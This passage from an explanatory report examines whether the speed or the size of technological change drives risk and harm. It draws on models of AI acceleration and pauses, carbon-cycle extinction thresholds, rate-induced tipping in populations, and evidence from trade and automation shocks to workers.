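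In their own, more extreme counterexample, society gets better at safety on a fixed timetable, however fast technology advances. If technology grows as the square root of time, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If it grows as time to the power of 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

The *Faster, please!* newsletter article *AI acceleration* used the 2024 paper to argue for faster AI progress and concluded that slowing it might be the biggest risk of all. That conclusion goes well beyond the paper's result, because AI could speed up while safety research and regulation didn't. But AI might also speed up safety research, which could bring faster AI closer to a balanced acceleration.

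Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Trammell and Aschenbrenner study how fast technology moves along a single path. In Gan's own model, a company can choose between making AI more capable and making it safer. In the main scenario, full-speed development of AI that surpasses top human experts takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research cuts this to 51 per cent without delaying any advance in capability. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, the same change cuts it to 14 per cent.

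In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan divides the same scenario's danger equally between state risk and step risk. The step risk is proportional to speed, as in Jones's model, so without safety research a slower path would only add state risk. But safety research lowers all later hazards, and a slower path allows more time for it. A twelve-month pause at the start adds about 0.02 to the cumulative hazard while society waits but cuts the later hazard from 1.39 to 0.49, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 per cent.

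This isn't independent evidence that a pause would work. Both percentages come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that the pause would produce the 40 per cent. As Gan points out, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

The timing of a pause also matters. By the end of Gan's 18 months, the state hazard is about 250 times what it was at the start. A pause then would leave society exposed to very dangerous systems, and little development would remain for the extra research to make safer. The best time to slow down in this scenario is before the systems become dangerous, though the reason to slow down is hardest to see then.

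Slowing only one country is another unbalanced change. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a leading country with a rival six months behind. The rival learns from the leader's advances and would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. If the rival keeps racing, some rules that make the leader's AI safer, such as a monthly limit on risk, raise global risk. These rules delay the leader mostly towards the end, when its systems are already highly capable, so the rival can catch up and become a second source of serious danger.

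### Whether society pays for enough safety

The Kuznets curve depends on someone choosing to pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who balances costs and benefits correctly, though the planner doesn't have to care much about the distant future. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and minister Andrew Leigh argued that markets and governments are likely to underinvest in preventing extinction. Future generations would benefit from prevention but can't pay for it, and each country can leave the cost to others.

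Rivalry may be a larger problem. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, one commenter argued that countries may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. That fear doesn't go away when people become rich. A wealthy country might give up a great deal of consumption to be safe, but decide the money is best spent on weapons.

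The quality of policy also affects how dangerous speed is. Without a policy response, going faster adds transition risk whenever *z* is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a brief acceleration can lower the risk at higher values of *z* if the planner responds with stricter safety measures. For example, suppose society plans two dangerous experiments and can halve the risk of each by halving its consumption while the experiment runs. If it runs them together, it has to cut consumption for only one period instead of two.

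This works for safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as testing sewage for new viruses, which can warn of an outbreak from any laboratory in the area. It doesn't work for protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy for itself. The result also applies only once society has started to make sacrifices for safety, so it gives us little reason to think that a rush beginning earlier would be safe.

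Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse the benefits of speed, but they say slowing down would make the world safer only if the policy failure were severe and lasting. That conclusion is reasonable for state risk. For transition risk, whether it holds depends on how steeply the hazard rises with speed and on whether the same safety measures can cover many experiments.

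### How to find out what speed does to the hazard

Jones and Gan assume that *z* is 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a range of values, but their models don't measure it. Accident records from laboratories or AI companies could give a rough estimate. Suppose a laboratory runs a hundred experiments a year and has two accidents, then doubles its pace. If the accidents come from the experiments themselves, four accidents a year would suggest that *z* is about 1, and eight would suggest that it is about 2. Fewer than four would suggest that each experiment had become safer.

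The laboratory may have sped up because its work had already become safer, or because a careless new manager took over. A better comparison would use delays unrelated to safety, such as a late delivery of equipment that slows some laboratories but not others. Researchers would also need to compare similar experiments and check that busy staff hadn't stopped reporting accidents.

Pauses could help separate state risk from transition risk. If a company stops releasing new AI systems for six months, any accidents in that time must come from systems already in use. A fall in accidents would suggest that new releases had been causing some of them, although the company might also have used the time to repair older systems.

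Even good accident records would leave two large gaps. Small accidents are common enough to count, but speed may not affect them in the same way as it affects catastrophes. Records from today's pace may also be a poor guide to a much faster one, particularly if the hazard jumps once safety staff can no longer keep up. In the table above, the cumulative hazard at a speed of 1 is 0.02 whether *z* is 1 or 2, but at a speed of 10 it is about nine times as high if *z* is 2.

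## When size decides and when speed decides

People and institutions may stop coping with a change once they fall too far behind it. How far they fall behind depends on the size of the change, its speed and how quickly they adapt. The following model, made for this report with invented numbers, illustrates how the three combine.

Suppose a technology changes the conditions society has to cope with by *v* points a year. Each year society closes a fraction 1/τ of the gap between those conditions and the ones it has adapted to, where τ is the adaptation time in years. If τ is 20, society closes 5 per cent of the gap each year. If *v* is 1, the gap grows until it levels off at 20 points, because 5 per cent of 20 is 1, so society closes the gap as fast as the technology widens it.

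In symbols, the lag *L* follows d*L*/d*t* = *v* − *L*/τ. If a change of total size *D* arrives steadily over *T* years, the lag peaks at the end of that time, when it is

*D* × (τ/*T*) × (1 − *e*^(−*T*/τ)).

Suppose also that society breaks down in some serious way if the lag passes 30 points.

| Size of change | Years taken | Adaptation time | Peak lag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 19.9 | copes |
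| 100 | 50 | 20 | 36.7 | fails |
| 100 | 1 | 20 | 97.5 | fails |
| 100 | 50 | 10 | 19.9 | copes |
| 25 | 1 | 20 | 24.4 | copes |

If a change takes much longer than the adaptation time, the peak lag is about *v*τ, so only speed matters. A change of 1,000 points at 1 point a year would leave society no further behind than a change of 100 points at the same speed. If a change is much shorter than the adaptation time, the peak lag is about *D*, so only size matters. Society has hardly begun to adjust when the change ends, so it makes little difference whether the change took a year or a week.

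This society therefore has two limits. It can survive any change of up to 30 points, however sudden, and a change of any size if its speed is at most 1.5 points a year. The first limit is the second multiplied by the adaptation time. A change of 100 points is safe only if it takes at least 64 years. Halving the adaptation time makes the 50-year change as safe as the 100-year change was before.

In the model, doubling the speed of a change raises the peak lag more than doubling its size if the change takes longer than about 24 years in this example, or 1.2 times the adaptation time. For the change that takes a century, doubling the speed raises the peak from 19.9 to 36.7, while doubling the size at the original speed raises it only to 20.0. For the one-year change, doubling the speed raises the peak from 97.5 to 98.8, while doubling the size at the original speed raises it to 190.

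Two people can therefore disagree about the same technology because they have different parts of society in mind. Suppose a change takes ten years. A company with an adaptation time of two years falls behind by at most a fifth of the change, and a slower change would reduce that lag a good deal. A legal system with an adaptation time of fifty years falls behind by nine tenths of the change, and stretching the change to twenty years would only reduce that to about eight tenths.

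The assumption that society closes a fixed fraction of the gap may be wrong. A body clock shifts by the same amount each day however far behind it is, and a court with a fixed number of judges may work similarly. If society can adjust by at most 1.5 points a year, the change of 100 points causes no lag when spread over 100 years. When spread over 50 years, it causes a lag that peaks at 25 points, which is now survivable. This assumption changes the exact figures, but there is still a critical size for sudden changes and a critical rate for long ones.

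### Harm without a breakdown

A society can also suffer from lag without collapsing. Factory workers died every year because the law was outdated, until the compensation laws arrived. If each point of lag does the same harm in each year it lasts, the total harm is proportional to *D*τ and doesn't depend on speed. With a change of 100 points and an adaptation time of 20 years, the total is 2,000 point-years of lag whether the change takes a century or a day. A slow change produces a smaller lag than a fast one, but that lag lasts for generations instead of shrinking soon.

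This is the best case for the reply that slow changes add up to large ones. Speed matters only if harm grows more than in proportion to the lag. Similarly, in the hazard example, faster development raised total risk only when danger rose more than in proportion to speed. If harm grows with the square of the lag, making the change in one year does about three times as much harm as spreading it over a century. A factory town can usually help a few families who have lost their income, but it may run out of money and jobs if half its families need help at once.

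### Thirty-one disturbances of the carbon cycle

Mass extinctions may involve the same two kinds of limit. In *Thresholds of catastrophe in the Earth system*, Rothman (2017) proposed that a disturbance of the ocean's carbon leads to mass extinction if it exceeds a critical rate, for slow disturbances, or a critical size, for fast ones. He started from the older idea that species die out when evolution fails to keep pace with changing conditions. But a limit on rate alone can't work for sudden changes, because even a trivial amount of carbon enters at an enormous rate if it is added in an instant. For disturbances shorter than some crossover time, the limit therefore has to be on size. Rothman's critical size is the critical rate multiplied by the crossover time, just as 30 is 1.5 times 20 in the lag model.

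Rothman collected 31 events from the past 542 million years in which the balance between two forms of carbon in rocks had shifted. From the extent and duration of each shift, he estimated how much carbon had entered or left the sea. A small share of the carbon from dead organisms is normally buried in rock. He based the critical rate on a physical limit, the complete end of this burial, which would leave enough carbon in circulation to add about 23 per cent to the normal supply. About half the events were close to this limit, and four of the five great mass extinctions were clearly above it.

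In Rothman's data, those four extinctions rank 7th, 9th, 15th and 19th among the 31 events by size, but first to fourth by rate. The second-largest disturbance, early in the Cambrian period, was about six times as large as the one at the end of the Permian, which came with the worst extinction of all. But the Cambrian one took nearly a million years instead of 60,000, and the variety of animal life increased. Among slow disturbances, speed was a much better guide to mass extinction than size. The third and fourth places by rate are close, however, and small errors in dating could change the order.

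For today's oceans, Rothman put the crossover time at about 10,000 years and the critical size at about 310 billion tonnes of carbon, give or take half. That makes the critical rate about 0.03 billion tonnes a year. When he wrote, the oceans were taking up about 2.3 billion tonnes a year from human activity, some 75 times as much. In his view, this rate doesn't in itself bring disaster, because people have been adding carbon for only a few centuries, and over so short a time the total matters instead. Between 1850 and 2017 the oceans absorbed about 155 billion tonnes. Projections of the total by 2100 ranged from just under the critical size to 74 per cent above it. Even if the total passed the critical size, Rothman expected the disruption to take about 10,000 years to peak.

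The evidence is much better for a critical rate than for a critical size. All 31 events lasted longer than 10,000 years, so they provide no evidence about what happens after a fast disturbance. Rothman calculated the critical size by multiplying the other two numbers, and he assumed the 50 per cent margin.

The critical rate has exceptions too. Eight events clearly exceeded it, but only four of them were mass extinctions. The other four include a sharp warming about 55.5 million years ago, which killed many single-celled creatures on the sea floor but caused no other major extinction. Rothman suggests that methane may have made the other four look larger than they were. The fifth great extinction came with one of the slowest disturbances in his data. He notes that the loss of variety in that case may be explained by fewer new species appearing, and that mass extinctions need not come from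 the carbon cycle at all. Extinctions may also have caused carbon disturbances, since the death of most marine life would disturb the ocean's carbon.

Rothman's *Characteristic disruptions of an excitable carbon cycle* (2019) gives a possible mechanism. Extra carbon dioxide makes seawater more acidic, which harms creatures with shells. Their shells normally help carry dead matter to the sea floor, so with fewer shells, more carbon stays near the surface. In the model, a small addition of carbon fades away, but one above a threshold sets off a surge driven by the ocean's own chemistry. For additions lasting more than about 10,000 years, the threshold is a fixed rate. For shorter ones, it is the critical size, a fixed total amount of carbon, so an addition that lasts half as long can be twice as fast before it sets off the surge.

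According to MIT News' *Breaching a “carbon threshold” could lead to mass extinction*, the oceans are absorbing carbon about ten times as fast as during the end-Permian extinction, but for a much shorter time, and in Rothman's model the two differences roughly cancel. The modelled ocean returns to its original state after tens of thousands of years, but any species that died out in the meantime would not come back.

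Later work on temperature supports a role for speed but makes it harder to dismiss size. *Thresholds of temperature change for mass extinctions* (Song, Kemp and colleagues, 2021) compared temperature changes with marine animal extinctions over 450 million years. Both the size and the rate of temperature change correlated with extinction, even when the five largest extinctions were excluded. The major extinctions came with changes of more than 5.2°C and rates above 10°C per million years. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, a review of past warming on land and at sea, also links extinction to both the size and the rate of warming.

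These correlations don't separate the effect of size from that of speed. Ancient rates are also hard to compare with modern ones, because an average over a million years can hide a burst of warming that lasted a few centuries, making past warming look slower than it was.

### A population with a rising minimum size

Rate-induced tipping is easiest to follow in a population that needs a minimum number of members. Below that number, animals may be too scarce to find mates, and the population dies out. Above it, the population grows until it fills its habitat. The disadvantage of belonging to a small population is called an Allee effect. Yoshioka (2026), in *Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect*, devised a model of such a population that can be solved exactly.

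If the population is *X*, the habitat has room for *K* and the minimum size is *a*, each member's contribution to growth is

*r* × (ln *K* − ln *X*) × (ln *X* − ln *a*).

This is positive when the population is between *a* and *K* and negative when it is below *a*. The constant *r* sets how fast the population grows or shrinks. Yoshioka found a change of variable that makes the equation linear.

The arithmetic is shortest if we count halvings. Suppose a lake has room for 1,600 fish. A population of 200 is three halvings below that, so *h* = 3. A minimum size of 100 is four halvings below, so *g* = 4. Writing *w* for 1/*h*, Yoshioka's equation becomes

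d*w*/d*t* = ρ(*gw* − 1).

Here ρ is *r* multiplied by ln 2, and we can set it at 0.1 a year. *w* rises as the population gets closer to filling the lake, and *w* = 0 means extinction.

Now suppose pollution raises the minimum size from 100 fish to 400, while the lake still has room for 1,600. To keep the solution simple, let *s* = 1/*g* rise steadily from ¼ to ½ over *T* years. In numbers of fish this is very nearly a straight line, with a minimum of 252 at the halfway point. The solution is

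*w* = [*p*/(*p* − 1)] × *s* + *C* × *s*ᵖ, where *p* = 4ρ*T*,

and the starting population fixes the constant *C*.

If the rise takes ten years, *p* is 4. A starting population of 200 makes *C* zero, so *w* is always four thirds of *s*. At the end of the rise, *w* is ⅔, which means one and a half halvings, or about 566 fish. The population is above the new minimum of 400 and keeps growing until it fills the lake.

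If the rise takes five years, *p* is 2 and *w* = 2*s* − (8/3)*s*². The population grows to 252 in two and a half years, but by then the minimum has also reached 252, and the population starts to shrink. After five years it is back at 200, half the minimum of 400, and it dies out about five and a half years later. The population survives only if the rise takes longer than about 8.6 years.

In both cases the pollution is the same and the lake could eventually support 1,600 fish. Speed decides the outcome only because the starting population lies between the old minimum and the new one. The 200 fish would survive even a sudden rise if the minimum rose only to 150, and a starting population of 500 would survive a sudden rise to 400.

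When a system tips at a critical level, slowing the change only delays the collapse. If pollution left the lake with room for only 300 fish, and the population needed at least 400 to survive, the fish would eventually die out however slowly the pollution built up. Limiting the speed of a change can therefore prevent the first kind of collapse, but preventing this kind requires limiting the total change.

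A change can also be too fast even when it is slow compared with a system's own speed of recovery. *Rate-Induced Tipping* explains that this happens when a small change in conditions moves the stable state a long way, so it compares the speed of recovery with the speed at which the stable state moves. The *v* in the lag model should likewise measure how fast the necessary adjustment grows, not how fast the technology improves. A chatbot that improves slightly, from just failing a school's coursework to just passing it, could force the school to redesign its whole assessment system.

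### When living things respond to size alone

In a second population model, the speed of a change could affect the outcome only when the size of the change was intermediate. *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems* describes a population that evolves while environmental stress rises to a maximum and stays there. The population survived at any speed if the maximum was below 1.95 on the model's scale, and collapsed at any speed if it was above 2.2. With a maximum of 2.0, the population survived when the stress took 100 days to build up but collapsed when it took 50.

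A population that couldn't evolve collapsed whenever the stress passed 1.95, however slowly it rose. The lag model gives the same result if the adaptation time is extremely long, because the peak lag then equals the full size of the change. Slower change therefore helps only those who can adapt in the extra time. *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems* (2023), which covers social systems as well as ecosystems, makes a similar distinction. Change that outpaces adaptation can cause rate-induced tipping, while weak or absent adaptation leads to tipping at a critical level.

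Biologists use models similar to the lag model, in which the best value of a trait, such as body size, keeps moving and a population evolves to follow it. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) reviews these models. As the population falls behind, natural selection becomes stronger, until evolution is as fast as the change in the environment and the lag stays constant. If the environment changes faster than a critical rate, the lag becomes so large that deaths outnumber births. When the change is sudden, the population can survive only a shift up to a certain size. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* applies the same reasoning to wild animals. It divides the critical rate by a measure of how strongly the population tracks the best trait value to find the largest lag the population can tolerate.

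Unlike a steady change, a sudden one stops, so a population that shrinks badly after a single shock may still adapt and recover. If the environment keeps changing, a population that has fallen too far behind has no chance to catch up. The lag model leaves out this possible recovery because it treats any lag above 30 as a final failure.

Estimates of the critical rate are low. Kopp and Matuszewski's rule of thumb is about 10 per cent of a trait's standard deviation per generation. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) put it at 2 to 4 per cent in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*. They simulated about 120,000 populations with characteristics typical of wild species, and only about 5 per cent kept up with the moving environment indefinitely. Half were extinct within 141 generations.

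Pagel and colleagues also warn that steady adaptation can be misleading. A population that changes every generation may seem to be keeping up while falling further behind, and may die out abruptly. Biologists often can't tell, because they seldom know which value of a trait would be best. A government that passes a new technology law every year could also be falling behind, and counting its laws would not show whether it was catching up.

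Slowing a change may also leave some danger. Panahi, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks*, simulated ten real networks of plants and their pollinators, running each from 100,000 different starting states. The chance of collapse rose steeply as soon as conditions began to worsen at all. They concluded that slowing the change may not always help unless its speed falls practically to zero.

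Their formula is less discouraging about slow changes. It gives the chance of collapse as *B* × *e*^(−*CT*), where *T* is the time the change takes and *B* and *C* are constants for each network. In the network from the Canary Islands, a sudden change causes collapse from 36 per cent of the starting states. The figure falls to about 5 per cent if the change takes ten of the model's units of time, and to less than 1 per cent if it takes twenty, though it never reaches zero.

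In the cyanobacteria model, van der Bolt and van Nes found that a temporary worsening of conditions could cause a temporary collapse, depending on how fast conditions worsened and how long they stayed that way. Abbott and colleagues add that a conservation measure that would have saved an ecosystem may fail if people introduce it too slowly.

### What doesn't carry over to societies

Unlike fish facing pollution, people can often prepare for a change. Suppose the society in the lag model faces a sudden change of 45 points, which would normally take it past the limit of 30. If it learns of the change ten years ahead and starts closing the expected gap at its usual 5 per cent a year, the lag will be only about 27 points when the change arrives. But preparing early requires people to predict the change correctly and give up arrangements that still work.

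Foresight can make things worse too. Depositors who expect a bank to fail will try to withdraw their money immediately, and the bank may then fail in a day instead of a year.

In most of these models the change comes from outside, but people produce their own technology. A struggling society can slow the change, as the Crown tried to do with the enclosures, or adapt faster by hiring inspectors or retraining workers. Competition can also push companies and governments to speed up even when everyone would prefer to slow down. A society also has no single adaptation time, since displaced workers, schools and courts adjust at different speeds and some depend on the others.

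The limits are also much harder to find. Even in ecology, a sharp critical rate may not exist. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that when a system is chaotic or subject to random shocks, a given rate of change has some probability of causing it to tip. For society, there is no agreed scale for the size of a change, let alone a known breaking point.

Suppose the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 points of lag. With an adaptation time of 20 years, the change of 100 points has about a 20 per cent chance of causing a breakdown if it takes a century and about a 37 per cent chance if it takes fifty years. The change of 25 points, which was safe at any speed when the limit was 30, has a 24 per cent chance if it takes one year. When the limit is uncertain, small changes are no longer guaranteed to be safe, but slowing a large change still lowers the risk.

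Yoshioka applied the population model to a social case, the membership of Japan's inland fishing cooperatives. Membership rose from about 215,000 in 1963 to 567,000 in 1983, then fell to 213,000 by 2023. In the fitted model, a threshold representing how unattractive membership has become rises above the actual number of members in late 1983, and the last member leaves in 2051.

The curve's good fit is weak evidence that the cooperatives declined because conditions changed too fast. Yoshioka fitted seven numbers to twelve observations, and many other models could produce a single rise and fall. The fitted threshold climbs from nearly zero to nearly the largest possible membership, so the size of the change may explain the decline just as well as its speed does. Yoshioka himself points to ageing members and environmental damage, and says the model can't identify the reason for the change.

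Biologists usually count adaptation as a success if the population survives, even if many of its members die. Kopp and Matuszewski mention a drought in which the beaks of Darwin's finches grew by two thirds of a standard deviation, while 85 per cent of the birds died. An economy might likewise recover from automation within a generation because the workers who lost their jobs had retired or died, most of them without ever finding good work again.

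Under the lag model, any outcome also counts as acceptable once society has adjusted to it. A society that had slowly handed all important decisions to machines and come to see this as normal would have a lag of zero, as would a country that had grown used to a dictatorship.

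## What past trade and automation shocks show

The adaptation times in the lag model were invented. Labour economists have come closer to measuring real ones, because tax records and long-running surveys follow the same workers for years after a new machine or foreign competitor arrives. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) used such evidence to estimate the size of two American shocks and how fast workers adjusted to them, then worked out whether slower change would have been better.

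Their model treats the economy as a set of islands. Each island stands for one kind of work, such as data entry or making cheap clothes, and at first every worker earns the same wage. Then a machine or a foreign supplier starts producing one island's goods more cheaply, and its costs keep falling for years. Wages on that island fall too, because buyers won't pay more for the same goods made by the island's workers. Wages elsewhere rise, since everyone else can now buy those goods for less. Each year, every worker still on the disrupted island has the same small chance of finding work on another one. Everyone eventually leaves and earns more than before, so workers are harmed only while they wait to move.

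### How fast workers leave

Lehr and Restrepo inferred workers' yearly chance of leaving a kind of work from how much they lost when its pay fell. The longer workers take to leave, the more they lose, from almost nothing if they could leave at once to the full drop in pay if they could never leave.

The evidence on automation comes from a survey that followed American workers from 1976 to 2007. Cortes (2012), in *Where Have the Routine Workers Gone?*, used it to study routine jobs, such as clerical and production work, which consist largely of set steps that a machine can copy. Using data from a later version of that study, Lehr and Restrepo found that by 2007 pay had grown 16 per cent less for people who had held routine jobs in 1985 than for comparable workers. This gap was about 70 per cent of the relative fall in pay for the routine jobs themselves, which fits the model if 2.7 per cent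 of the affected workers moved to other work each year.

Cortes also found that workers who left routine jobs for service jobs had wage growth about 14 per cent lower over two years than those who stayed, but 5 to 12 per cent higher over ten years. Those who became managers or professionals did better from the start, but they tended to be more able. Someone with rent to pay might reasonably stay in a declining job because the first two years after moving to service work would be hard.

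China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 2 per cent in 1990 to 5 per cent in 2000 and 12 per cent in 2007. *Trade Adjustment* (2014), by Autor, Dorn and colleagues, used social security records to follow Americans who worked in manufacturing in 1991 and measure their earnings until 2007. Over the period, a worker whose industry was at the 75th percentile of exposure to new Chinese competition lost 46 per cent of a year's pay more than one whose industry was at the 25th percentile. American demand could also have increased imports, so the paper used the growth of China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase that came from China.

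Well-paid workers changed employers with little loss, while low-paid workers mostly moved to other manufacturing jobs, where they often faced competition from Chinese imports again. Lehr and Restrepo reproduced these losses by assuming that only 1.8 per cent of affected workers left each year.

| Case | Share moving to other work each year | Years until half have moved | Years if retirement also counts |
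|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese import competition | 1.8% | 39 | 18 |
| Automation of routine jobs | 2.7% | 26 | 15 |
| Colombia's tariff cuts | 3% | 23 | 14 |
| Rate needed to justify the speed of Colombia's cuts | 20% | 3.5 | 3 |

The last column also includes retirement. In the model, 2 per cent of workers retire each year, and young people start their careers elsewhere. For Chinese imports, retirement accounts for more of the adjustment than moving does.

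In the lag model, the two American rates give adaptation times of about 26 years for trade and 21 years for automation, counting retirement. Lehr and Restrepo's data cover 16 years of rising Chinese imports and about 21 years of routine-job automation. For shocks that long, doubling the size of either one would have raised the peak lag more than doubling its speed would.

The leaving rates depend on other figures in the model. For example, Lehr and Restrepo assume that automation eventually makes the affected work about 30 per cent cheaper. They take this number from research on industrial robots and apply it to clerks and sales staff as well.

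### What the shocks cost and what a slower pace would have saved

Lehr and Restrepo estimate workers' losses as equivalent permanent cuts in spending. The loss was 1 to 3 per cent for workers in routine jobs disrupted by automation and 9.5 to 12 per cent for workers displaced by Chinese competition. Losses are at the higher end of these ranges if people can't borrow or share the risk of being stuck. Slides for an earlier version put the loss from automation at 5 to 7 per cent with the same rate of workers leaving disrupted jobs, so the estimate is sensitive to the rest of the model.

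They conclude that a temporary tax would have helped. It would have started at roughly 5 to 10 per cent on Chinese imports and 7.5 to 10 per cent on automation. In the version that phases it out fastest, it would have fallen to about 1 per cent by 2005 for imports and by 2020 for automation. A tax keeps the price of the cheaper goods up for a while, so the wages of the people competing with them fall more slowly. If workers can save, the best policy is to hold back the new technology or imports almost completely for four or five years, which gives people time to save and look for other work.

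With the tax, workers in routine jobs would have broken even or gained up to 1 per cent. Workers facing Chinese competition would still have lost almost 9 per cent in some versions of the model, so most of their loss would remain even at the model's optimal pace.

The results for different products show the effect of speed more directly. Lehr and Restrepo assume that costs eventually fall by the same amount for every disrupted product and that workers leave at the same rate, so only the timing differs. In their model, the best tax in 2000 was 8.5 per cent on Chinese leather goods and below 1 per cent on plastics. Competition in leather had come faster, so its workers had more to gain from a delay.

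A government would have no reason to slow trade or automation if it could pay the displaced workers directly, but they are hard to identify. The United States has a programme for people who lose their jobs to trade, but Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that its payments rose by less than one cent for each dollar of earnings lost to trade. Broader benefits also go to many people whose jobs are safe and, in Lehr and Restrepo's model, weaken the incentive to work.

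### Slowing use and slowing invention

Lehr and Restrepo also simulated the technology itself advancing half as fast but eventually reaching the same level. This would have made people worse off on average, by 0.42 per cent for automation and 0.05 per cent for Chinese imports, even with no taxes in place. Displaced workers would have gained from slower invention too, but by less than everyone else would have lost.

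Suppose a machine can make a shirt for £8. People who sew shirts by hand then have to accept £8 as well. A 10 per cent tax on machine-made shirts raises the price to £8.80, so the sewers earn 80p more per shirt. The government also collects 80p on each machine-made shirt, which it can hand back to the public. Now suppose there is no tax, but the machine is less advanced and makes a shirt for £8.80. Shoppers pay the same price and the sewers earn the same wage, but the extra 80p is spent on materials and labour, so the government has no revenue to hand back.

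Taxing the new machine also has a cost, because it stops some people from using a machine that would have been slightly cheaper. If the tax is small, this cost is tiny, since those people were nearly indifferent between the two machines. Slower invention, by contrast, raises the cost of every shirt the new machine makes. A government that wants a slower transition can tax the new machine until it costs as much as the old one, so with the best taxes in place, faster invention is always an improvement in the model.

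The numbers of workers who gain and lose also matter. About 28 per cent of workers were in the routine jobs that automation disrupted, and the other 72 per cent gained about 8 per cent. Chinese competition displaced only 1.6 per cent of workers, while the rest gained about 0.6 per cent. The average gain across all workers was about 0.4 per cent from Chinese imports and about 5 per cent from automation, and slower invention postpones the gain from automation.

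This is good evidence against slowing invention to protect workers, so long as a government can tax the technology's use. But Lehr and Restrepo assume that such taxes don't affect the pace of technical progress. In practice, taxing use may also slow invention, because a firm that expects heavy taxes on a machine may not develop it.

The model also leaves out congestion. A college that can retrain 500 people a year may serve 5,000 poorly if they all arrive together. Lehr and Restrepo think this is an important reason for gradual change, but they assume that a worker's chance of moving doesn't depend on how many others are trying to move. Including congestion would strengthen the case for slower use and might reverse the result on slower invention.

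Beraja and Zorzi (2023) argue that a government should slow automation even if it doesn't care about inequality. In their model, firms automate too much because they and displaced workers value the effects of automation differently over time. Slowing automation leaves more to consume early in the transition, when displaced workers need it most. Beraja and Zorzi find that the best speed is considerably lower than the speed in an unregulated market. Lehr and Restrepo also favor slowing the use of a technology, but for a different reason.

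### Colombia's two-year reform

Colombia offers a test in which the government chose how fast to lower trade barriers. From 1990 to 1992, it cut average effective tariffs (which include surcharges and other barriers) on manufactured imports by 45 percentage points. Imports rose from 10 per cent of national income in 1989 to 15 per cent in 1993.

Earlier research had found that a tariff cut of 10 percentage points lowered an industry's pay by about 1 per cent relative to other industries. Such a gap would not have lasted if workers could have moved freely. Lehr and Restrepo matched it by assuming that about 3 per cent of workers left the affected industries each year. At that rate, about a quarter of the protection that Colombia removed should still have been in place in 2000. Only a rate of about 20 per cent a year would have justified removing it as fast as Colombia did.

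In the model, the reform made most workers 2.4 per cent better off, but the 3.4 per cent of workers it displaced were 10 to 12 per cent worse off. A slower reform would have reduced the displaced workers' loss by one or two percentage points and everyone else's gain by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

The Colombian government first planned a gradual reform but changed its mind, partly because it feared that firms would not believe in it and that opponents would stop it halfway. The model assumes that a government can announce a schedule lasting decades and keep to it. If going slowly had carried a one in ten chance of losing the whole reform, most workers' expected loss from that risk would have been about 0.24 per cent, slightly more than their loss from the delay itself. The 20 per cent figure is therefore too strict a standard unless the government is sure it will finish the reform.

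### Places recover before people do

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) tracked American workers and towns from 2000 to 2019, longer than earlier research on the Chinese import shock. By 2019, areas that were more exposed by one standard deviation had lost manufacturing jobs equal to about 1.4 per cent of their original working-age population, relative to less exposed areas, but had gained other jobs equal to about 3.5 per cent. Most of the rapid recovery came after 2014, more than a decade after China joined the World Trade Organization.

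Most of the people who took the new jobs were not the workers who had lost the old ones. Many had been children in 2000, and others were immigrants in their first American job. Former factory workers were less likely than similar workers elsewhere to take a job in another area. By 2019 they were almost as likely to be employed as similar workers from less exposed places, but fewer of them had well-paid jobs. Autor and colleagues note that these workers did not fully recover their lost earnings.

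A study of local job numbers would show a recovery after about fifteen years, even though the original workers never fully recovered. As in farming, much of the adaptation happened because a new generation replaced the old one, but this time the decline was too fast for workers to reach retirement first.

Job loss doesn't always have such lasting effects. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement*, studied every firm that closed in West Germany between 2000 and 2005. The most common loss over the next five years was only three months' pay, and about a quarter of the workers gained. A minority with catastrophic losses accounted for much of the average loss. Workers who did well changed occupation, industry or region straight away, while those who did badly made about as many changes, but later and between spells of unemployment.

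Outcomes varied widely even among people of the same age and education who had done the same job at the same firm. This fits the island model, in which identical workers leave at different times by chance. But the German workers moved much faster than 2 or 3 per cent a year. One likely reason is that when a single firm closes, its competitors still need the same skills, whereas workers leaving a declining industry have to compete for jobs that need different skills.

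According to Fortune (2026), Goldman Sachs found that American workers who lost jobs in occupations disrupted by technology took about a month longer to find work than those from more stable fields, and their real earnings fell by over 3 per cent more in their new jobs. They often ended up in more routine work, because the technology that replaced them had made their skills less valuable. Those who lost their jobs between the ages of 25 and 35 built up less wealth afterwards, largely because they bought homes later.

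According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 66.1 per cent of Americans who had recently lost a job they had held for at least three years were working again in January 2026. Another 18.3 per cent were unemployed, and 15.7 per cent had left the labour force. These figures don't show what the new jobs paid.

Researchers still disagree about whether governments could identify the people likely to suffer most. Hanushek and colleagues found that workers' recorded characteristics predicted little. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, which uses Swedish data, also found that earnings losses varied widely among workers of similar age and schooling, but industry and local conditions explained a substantial part of the variation between workplaces. The largest losses fell on workers who were already vulnerable. If Sweden is typical, help aimed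 at particular towns and industries could achieve some of what a tax on machines would.

The leaving rate may change as shocks accumulate. In *Robotization and occupational mobility*, Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026) report that American workers have become much less likely to move into better-paid occupations since 2000, partly because of industrial robots. People who expect to earn less over their lives also get less education. Workers could then adapt more slowly to a second shock than they did to the first.

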